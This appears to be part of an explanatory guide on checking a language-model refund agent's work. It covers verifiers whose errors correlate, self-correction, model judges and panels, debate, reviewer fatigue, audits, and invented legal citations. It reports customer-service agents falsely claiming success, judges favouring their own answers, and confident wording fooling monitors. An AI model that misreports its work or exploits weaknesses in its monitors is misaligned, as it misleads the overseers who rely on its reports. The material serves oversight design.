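Suppose the agent again gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong, and a verifier catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct cases (all figures are invented). The verifier flags 125 cases, of which 80 (64%) are errors and 45 are correct, and it misses the other 20 errors.

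A second verifier with the same catch rate would leave only 4 of those 20 errors if its misses were independent of the first one's. If it caught only a fifth of the errors the first one missed, it would leave 16. Its overall catch rate would still be 80% if it also caught 76 of the 80 errors the first one found, so testing each verifier separately would not reveal that they miss many of the same errors. The second verifier also adds false alarms, about 43 if they are independent of the first one's.

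Adding verifiers can't remove errors that none of them can detect. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives the resulting limit on reliability. If the agent makes 900 right decisions and 100 wrong ones, and no verifier can detect 10 of the errors, even an endless chain of verifiers that never rejected a right decision would pass those 10 errors. Of the 910 decisions it passed, 98.9% would be right.

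### Rereading in the same session

Early research on self-correction was discouraging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they reread it without outside feedback. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that many of the reported successes depended on unrealistic set-ups or unfair comparisons.

Newer models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without tools. The table, calculated from their published rates, shows how often a revision fixed a wrong answer or made a right one wrong. In the logic task, models look for values that satisfy a formula, and BBEH is a set of hard reasoning problems.

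| Model and task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic | 68% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH (open-ended) | 9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH (open-ended) | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (open-ended) | 14% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 16% | 27% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam still rose slightly, from 34% to 35%, because it started with many more wrong answers than right ones. The refund agent is right 90% of the time, so if rereading fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates, it would correct 16 errors and introduce about 245 new ones. Treating a changed answer as a flag for review is safer than letting it replace the original.

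A model may also fail to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models missed errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else. The open models tested missed 64.5% on average, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 41.4%. Noticing a mistake may not be enough either. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), a wrong draft generally continued to influence models' attempts at a number puzzle after they had recognized it was wrong.

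### A fresh session or a different model

Starting a new session removes the draft's history and uses fewer tokens. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) estimates that a typical review takes about 5,000 tokens of input, compared with more than 50,000 in the session that produced the work. In its experiment, Claude reviewed 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), gave the same material to models from other companies. The reviewers in the last four rows below saw only the finished work.

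| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 28% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in same session | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |

Reviewing in a fresh session was clearly better than reviewing twice in the same session, but not clearly better than reviewing once. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its combined score for catches and false alarms wasn't significantly higher than the fresh Claude session's. The false alarms may be overstated, because reviewers got no credit for finding real mistakes that hadn't been planted.

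Pairing two different models helped more. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two fresh Claude reviews. The two models tended to miss the same errors. In the runs that Song paired, GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude had missed, and a second Claude review found only 9% of those. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

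The study is small, has one author, and used material in Korean. Software matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The study compares the number of reviews but not their cost.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of 37 open models on nine sets of questions in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the refund example, the first verifier accepts 855 right decisions and 20 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 97.7%, a gain of 7.7 points.

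Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled the ones they were judging. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

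A second session can still help if the verifier has something new to examine. *VeriHarness* (2026) has a model compare several attempts at the same task and investigate specific claims on which they disagree.

### Judging whole runs

Judges are less reliable on an agent's run than on a single answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested recent models on web-agent runs that experts had labelled. Of the runs that the general-purpose models judged successful, 77% to 89% were. But the models recognized only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, so as verifiers they would have flagged at least a third of those runs as failures.

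A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it checks. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that considered only the outcome flagged 34% of runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool and 33% of clean runs, so it was hardly better than guessing. A 14-billion-parameter judge that checked each step caught all of these faults and flagged no clean runs. An 8-billion-parameter version also caught all the faults, but only because it flagged every run.

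Confident wording can also sway judges. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), model judges were poor at spotting false reports of success by customer-service agents, apparently because they relied on confident closing language. Simple classifiers trained on labelled runs gave a better first warning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers more assertive, which moved verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary prompt and by at most 2 points under one alternative prompt. The shop could reduce this problem by showing the judge the agent's actions without its closing message.

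A judge may also favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each judge placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that quality can be mistaken for bias, since a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. The medical study partly avoids this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer, and even the weakest models favoured their own answers.

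### When judging is easier than producing

A second model is most useful when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a sudoku. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification in mathematics and logic than in factual questions, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that when models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, they usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly.

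Facts that a model has half learned are a partial exception. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. But smaller models trained on an updated fact gave the new answer while often accepting both the old and the new one as correct. A verifier relying on memory might likewise approve both a 14-day and a 30-day return period.

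*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and models had more trouble noticing a missing premise than a contradiction or an invented detail. In Song's comparison, GPT-5.4 found 58% of planted factual errors but only 21% of missing functions. A verifier for the refund agent could therefore notice that two dates conflict but overlook that the agent never asked how the lid cracked. A checklist of required information would make the omission easier to find.

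### How many votes a panel is worth

If several judges vote, the value of each extra vote depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges and an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

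The nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On another set, the panel was right on 78% and its best member on 84%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

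Adding more judges to a panel barely helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes on whether an answer was right. In panels of five or seven, replacing up to two strong but redundant models with less accurate ones made the panel more diverse and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on a leaderboard of 349 models and 60% of the time on one with 71. Both rates were at least about double the study's baselines. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A team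 that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less independent verification than it expects.

### Debate makes agreement less informative

In a debate, models read one another's answers and then revise their own. *Debate or Vote* (2025) analyzes this process mathematically and concludes that debate alone doesn't change the models' expected accuracy, since a model is as likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one as the reverse. The paper attributes most of the reported gains to voting on the models' answers.

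In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from different companies judged computer programs, first separately and then after reading one another's verdicts. After one round of this debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 40% to 95%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the debate, the judges had disagreed on two-thirds of the programs the panel got wrong, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous.

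Persuasion seems to explain little of the increase in agreement, since asking the judges to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts produced 80% of it. The figures cover only the 291 of 600 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and these were easier than the rest.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate among three copies of a small model with the same number of rounds in which each copy reflected separately. For two of the three models tested, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the initial answers. But the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer was 3 to 7 percentage points higher after debate than after separate reflection. In longer debates, the three copies' votes were equivalent to roughly one independent vote.

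Discussion can still beat voting. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), discussion was most valuable in the rare cases when agents overturned a wrong majority. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) finds that the benefit shrinks when agents keep their disagreement to themselves. If the shop wants a discussion, it should record each judge's verdict beforehand and send split decisions to a person, even if the judges later agree.

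### Testing a verifier before relying on it

To test the verifier, the shop can copy refund decisions that people have confirmed as correct and plant one error in each copy. The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, such as a missed exclusion in the policy, and the test should also include some real mistakes from the logs. The verifier then judges both versions of each decision, with no label showing which one contains the error.

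The clean versions are essential because they show how often a verifier rejects correct work. In one test in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), two verifiers rejected every clean case and still missed a few bad ones, so rejecting everything would have worked better. The share of cases with errors also affects how good a verifier looks. If half the test cases contain errors, a verifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases will be right in 94% of its flags. In the shop's ordinary traffic, where one request in ten is wrong, that falls to 64%.

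If the shop uses two verifiers, it should count the errors that both miss, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) does for combinations of rules and model judges. This takes more planted errors than testing one verifier. If the first verifier catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 71% to 87%. If the second then catches 4 of the remaining 20, the 95% interval for its catch rate on errors the first misses is about 8% to 42%.

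The shop should repeat the test when either model changes, even for an upgrade. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors were harder for verifiers to catch, because the reasoning contains fewer contradictions and stays consistent with an early mistake. A better refund agent might make 50 errors instead of 100, but if the verifier's catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, 20 errors would still get through.

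## Testing whether the whole system does less harm

Errors that get past the verifier are only part of what the shop loses. The verifier also holds up correct refunds, people have to review everything it flags, and its warnings help only if those people act on them. A benchmark that counts hallucinations leaves all of this out, and it usually counts every error the same. Suppose an update removes 50 wrong delivery dates from the refund agent's messages, each of which cost the shop $5 in complaints, but causes five more wrong refunds at $200 each. The agent now makes 45 fewer mistakes, and the shop loses $750 more. (All the shop's figures are invented.)

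Abstaining can also cause harm, which is easiest to see in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 1,100 tasks built from 100 real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. Experts rated how much good or harm would come from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions. Following the AI systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Recommending nothing would have avoided hallucinations but could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. *IatroBench* (2026), which used Claude Opus as the judge, found a similar imbalance, with GPT-5.2 scoring 0.09 for harmful advice and 1.13 for harmful omissions.

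### Switching off one layer at a time

A test of the whole system runs the same tasks several times, with a different layer switched off each time. The shop could replay 1,000 past requests with known correct outcomes in a copy of its database. For each version of the system, it adds up:

loss = cost of errors that got through + cost of reviews + cost of refused requests + cost of delay

The table uses the verifier from the previous section, which flags 80 of the agent's 100 errors and also wrongly flags 45 correct decisions. A wrong refund still costs $200 and a review $8. The table is for an agent that refuses nothing, and it leaves out delay.

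| Set-up | Wrong refunds paid | Reviews | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Verifier, reviewers stop every flagged error | 20 | 125 | $5,000 |
| Verifier, reviewers wave through a quarter of flagged errors | 40 | 125 | $9,000 |
| Review of everything, reviewers stop every error | 0 | 1,000 | $8,000 |
| Review of everything, reviewers wave through a quarter of errors | 25 | 1,000 | $13,000 |

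Careless reviewing adds $4,000 to the loss even though the verifier catches as many errors as before, so a test of the verifier alone would not reveal the problem. Delay can also change the comparison. If each review makes a customer wait, and each wait costs the shop $4 in complaints, the verifier's 125 reviews add $500 to the loss and reviewing everything adds $4,000.

Switching off only one layer at a time can make useful layers seem to add little. With the two overlapping verifiers described earlier, 16 errors get through. With either verifier off, 20 get through, so each seems to prevent only four errors. But with both off, all 100 get through. The shop should therefore also test each layer alone and the agent with no layers.

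Expensive errors are often rare, so the total is unreliable. If one request in 1,000 leads to a $5,000 loss, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen requests has a 37% chance of including no such request. The shop can add known expensive cases to the test and weight them by how often they occur in practice.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Some published studies compare several methods on the same tasks, though none of those described here includes this full test. Wu and colleagues compared 20 language models with four medical tools that retrieve clinical sources, and the tools had the lowest rates of severe error. The general-purpose models also did better when several worked together. The medical tools probably differ from the general models in more than retrieval, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The layers also interact, since a prompt that encouraged complete advice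 helped the general models but made the retrieval tools worse.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) compared ordinary models, a method that makes them abstain, and models trained to check their own facts. The ordinary models answered more than 90% of questions in most settings but got many wrong. The abstention method was more precise but often answered fewer than 30% of HotpotQA questions. Self-checking gave a better balance between wrong answers and unanswered questions.

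*MedSNIP* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on medical fact-checking. Adding retrieval did not improve the model's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) when it judged nearly every claim. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 only when the system skipped the 37% of claims it was less sure about, so the gain came from abstaining. Neither study measures the harm from leaving cases unanswered, so neither can show which method does the least harm.

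### What people do with expressed doubt

Several recent experiments have tested how people respond to a warning, which replaying requests in a copy of the database doesn't show. Their results are mixed.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording such as "Plant experts agree". On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. They also rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63), although one wrong answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants rated the answers but didn't have to act on them, so the experiment can't show whether the labels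 would have prevented a bad decision.

Wording may matter more than these small differences suggest. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did.

In their own experiment, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. The model's answers came with no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or highlights on uncertain words. Participants could also follow links and search the web.

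*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) tested highlights on whole sentences. Twelve people completed 960 trials, answering questions about invented company documents using AI answers that sometimes contained planted errors. Some versions used one colour for every doubtful sentence, while others used separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences.

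| Study | Display | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues | None | 65.7% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | One score per answer | 61.7% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Score for each step | 64.6% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Highlighted words | 64.8% |
| Kamei and colleagues | None | 78.1% |
| Kamei and colleagues | Highlights in one colour | 84.4% |
| Kamei and colleagues | Highlights in two colours | 87.5% |
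| Kamei and colleagues | Two colours and explanations | 86.9% |

Highlighting improved people's accuracy in the second experiment, but no display did in the first. This may be because the second experiment's highlights were much better. GPT-5 had compared each sentence with the source documents and labelled 96.5% correctly. The first experiment used GPT-4o mini's token probabilities and stated confidence, and such scores are often high for wrong answers. When Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels in a smaller follow-up, people answered less accurately. Participants also preferred the version with explanations, although it didn't measurably help them, so a shop shouldn't choose a display by asking its reviewers which one they like.

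Some displays changed behaviour in unhelpful ways. In the medical experiment, highlighting uncertain words raised the share of people who agreed with the model from 67% to 73%. With the diagram of reasoning steps, people clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have relied on the diagram instead of checking.

Explanations carry a similar risk. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. Explanations led people to accept more answers, and false trust was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against an answer. In the refund example, the careless reviewers approve 20 wrong refunds and 45 correct ones among the flagged cases, so their false trust is 20/65, or 31%.

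*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), found that general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had the weakest and most mixed effects. Source citations worked better because they made checking easier, and descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked promising. Warning the refund reviewers that "the agent often misses the exclusion for misuse" is therefore probably better than telling them "this decision may be wrong".

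People may also check answers less because they know the system has checks. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean the chatbot had already verified its answer. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume someone has checked any text without a highlight. This assumption is most dangerous when a model repeats the same mistake every time, because scores based on agreement leave the mistake unhighlighted. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students trusted AI study materials labeled as checked by an expert. The label could easily stay in place after the checking became cursory or an update changed the model's output.

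### Reviewers under load

People who review an agent's work all day may also become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews over seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog.

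The rise in approval may reflect better agents, since all four of the main ones received updates during 2025, but two results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. First, approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date, and the reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less. Second, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the study didn't measure the code's quality, so it can't show that more defects got through.

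A stricter verifier can do more harm than a lenient one if the extra reviews make reviewers tire or lose interest. Suppose the shop adjusts its verifier to catch 90 of the 100 errors instead of 80, which increases the number of reviews from 125 to 300. If the reviewers stop every flagged error, the loss falls from $5,000 to $4,400. But if they already approve a quarter of flagged errors and the extra work raises this to half, the shop issues 55 wrong refunds and the loss rises from $9,000 to $13,400. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion from a model of reviewers' fatigue, not a study of people.

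The Kenyan clinic network Penda Health had a problem with excessive alerts from AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that clinicians may start ignoring alerts when the tool raises too many. Penda therefore reserved red alerts, which clinicians had to acknowledge before continuing, for serious risks. Yellow alerts were optional to read, and green meant no concern. The team also relaxed the rule for incomplete patient histories because it was setting off too many red alerts.

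A shop could set a daily limit on reviews per person and slow the agent down when the queue exceeds it, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and barring people from reviewing work if they benefit from its approval. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on closing requests quickly has a reason to approve everything.

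### Outcomes in real use

Penda's study, which covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, is the strongest field evidence here. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent doctors read the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14.

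The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was written mainly by people from Penda and from OpenAI, whose model ran the tool. AI Consult checked people's decisions, whereas the refund reviewers check an agent's, so the study doesn't show how well people catch an agent's confident errors.

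Wu and colleagues tested a different arrangement with 101 doctors, who each wrote plans for six past cases. The doctors did better with access to AI than without it, but they often left out the model's good recommendations and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Members of the public may have even more trouble using a model's advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people with a medical chatbot identified the relevant condition less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources. Neither study followed real patients, so they measured the quality of decisions, not the resulting harm.

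In customer service, the evidence of harm comes mostly from individual cases. Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the site, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and Blanchard and colleagues found that studies of such AI advisers in real use are rare. No published trial seems to have switched an agent's verifier on for some real customers and off for others, then counted the money the customers or the company lost.

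Research on software agents has a similar gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that studies of people overseeing AI mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Yu and colleagues studied real reviews but had no record of later defects. A company with bug reports could fill this gap by comparing defects in fully reviewed changes with defects in similar changes that weren't fully reviewed.

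### Invented citations in court

Court filings show that harm can continue even when checking is easy. A lawyer can usually check that a case exists by searching for its name. Software can check academic references in a similar way. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a database lookup caught 82% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of genuine ones. Excluding the roughly one in seven entries that the lookup couldn't verify raised the catch rate to 99%.

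*AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database, mainly lists court cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on something an AI had invented, usually a citation. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

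One of the earliest cases, *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023, shows why the check has to come from outside the model. Two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Even a warning about a specific mistake doesn't always work. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court to stop citing invented cases, then did it again in the next sentence.

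The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider the total very large. But the most recent figures may still rise as he finds more cases. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of 712 in December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, which suggests that Charlotin found more than 200 of them later.

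The count also can't be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI, and it doesn't measure the harm to clients or courts. It may miss subtler errors, such as real cases that don't support the lawyer's argument. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a change to Florida's court rules requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Its effect on harm will depend on whether lawyers look the cases up.

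### Monitoring after release

Once the refund agent is in use, the shop sees the cases that the verifier flags, but it has to audit a random sample of unflagged cases to find the errors that the verifier misses. In the example, 875 of every 1,000 requests go through without a flag, and 20 of them (2.3%) are wrong. Auditing 100 of the 875 costs $800 and finds about two errors on average, but there is a 9% chance that it finds none. A clean audit of that size is weak evidence that the verifier misses few errors, so the shop should combine results over several months. If the shop audits refunds before paying them, it can also correct the errors it finds.

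Penda's quality team similarly examined the output of an early version of AI Consult in 100 randomly chosen visits. It found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess, which still allows a true rate of up to about 3%. The audit also showed that clinicians often ignored correct advice.

The shop also needs to test its reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known errors to the normal review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch at their usual workload. The shop could add 20 wrong refunds a month and have software block payment on all of them. If reviewers approve five, their estimated miss rate is 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%, so detecting a modest change would take several months.

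Changes in the scores are an early warning, but they can have good or bad causes. Suppose the verifier used to flag 125 of every 1,000 requests and now flags 80. The agent may have improved, or the verifier may be missing more errors. If audits still find errors in about 2% of unflagged cases, the agent has probably improved. If they find errors in 5%, the verifier has probably got worse, or the requests have changed. At Penda, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, apparently because they had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered red alerts.

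A model update can change the agent's errors, its confidence scores and how convincing its mistakes look to reviewers. Before each update, the shop should replay its stored requests with the layers on and off, and refit the recalibration curve if the scores have changed. The test should include reworded requests with the same correct outcome, because every system that Wu and colleagues tested did worse when they changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice. The new version can then process live requests without being able to pay anyone, while the old version still handles the refunds. If the new version's proposed decisions are sound, the shop can give it a random tenth of requests and compare the two versions' losses before switching completely.
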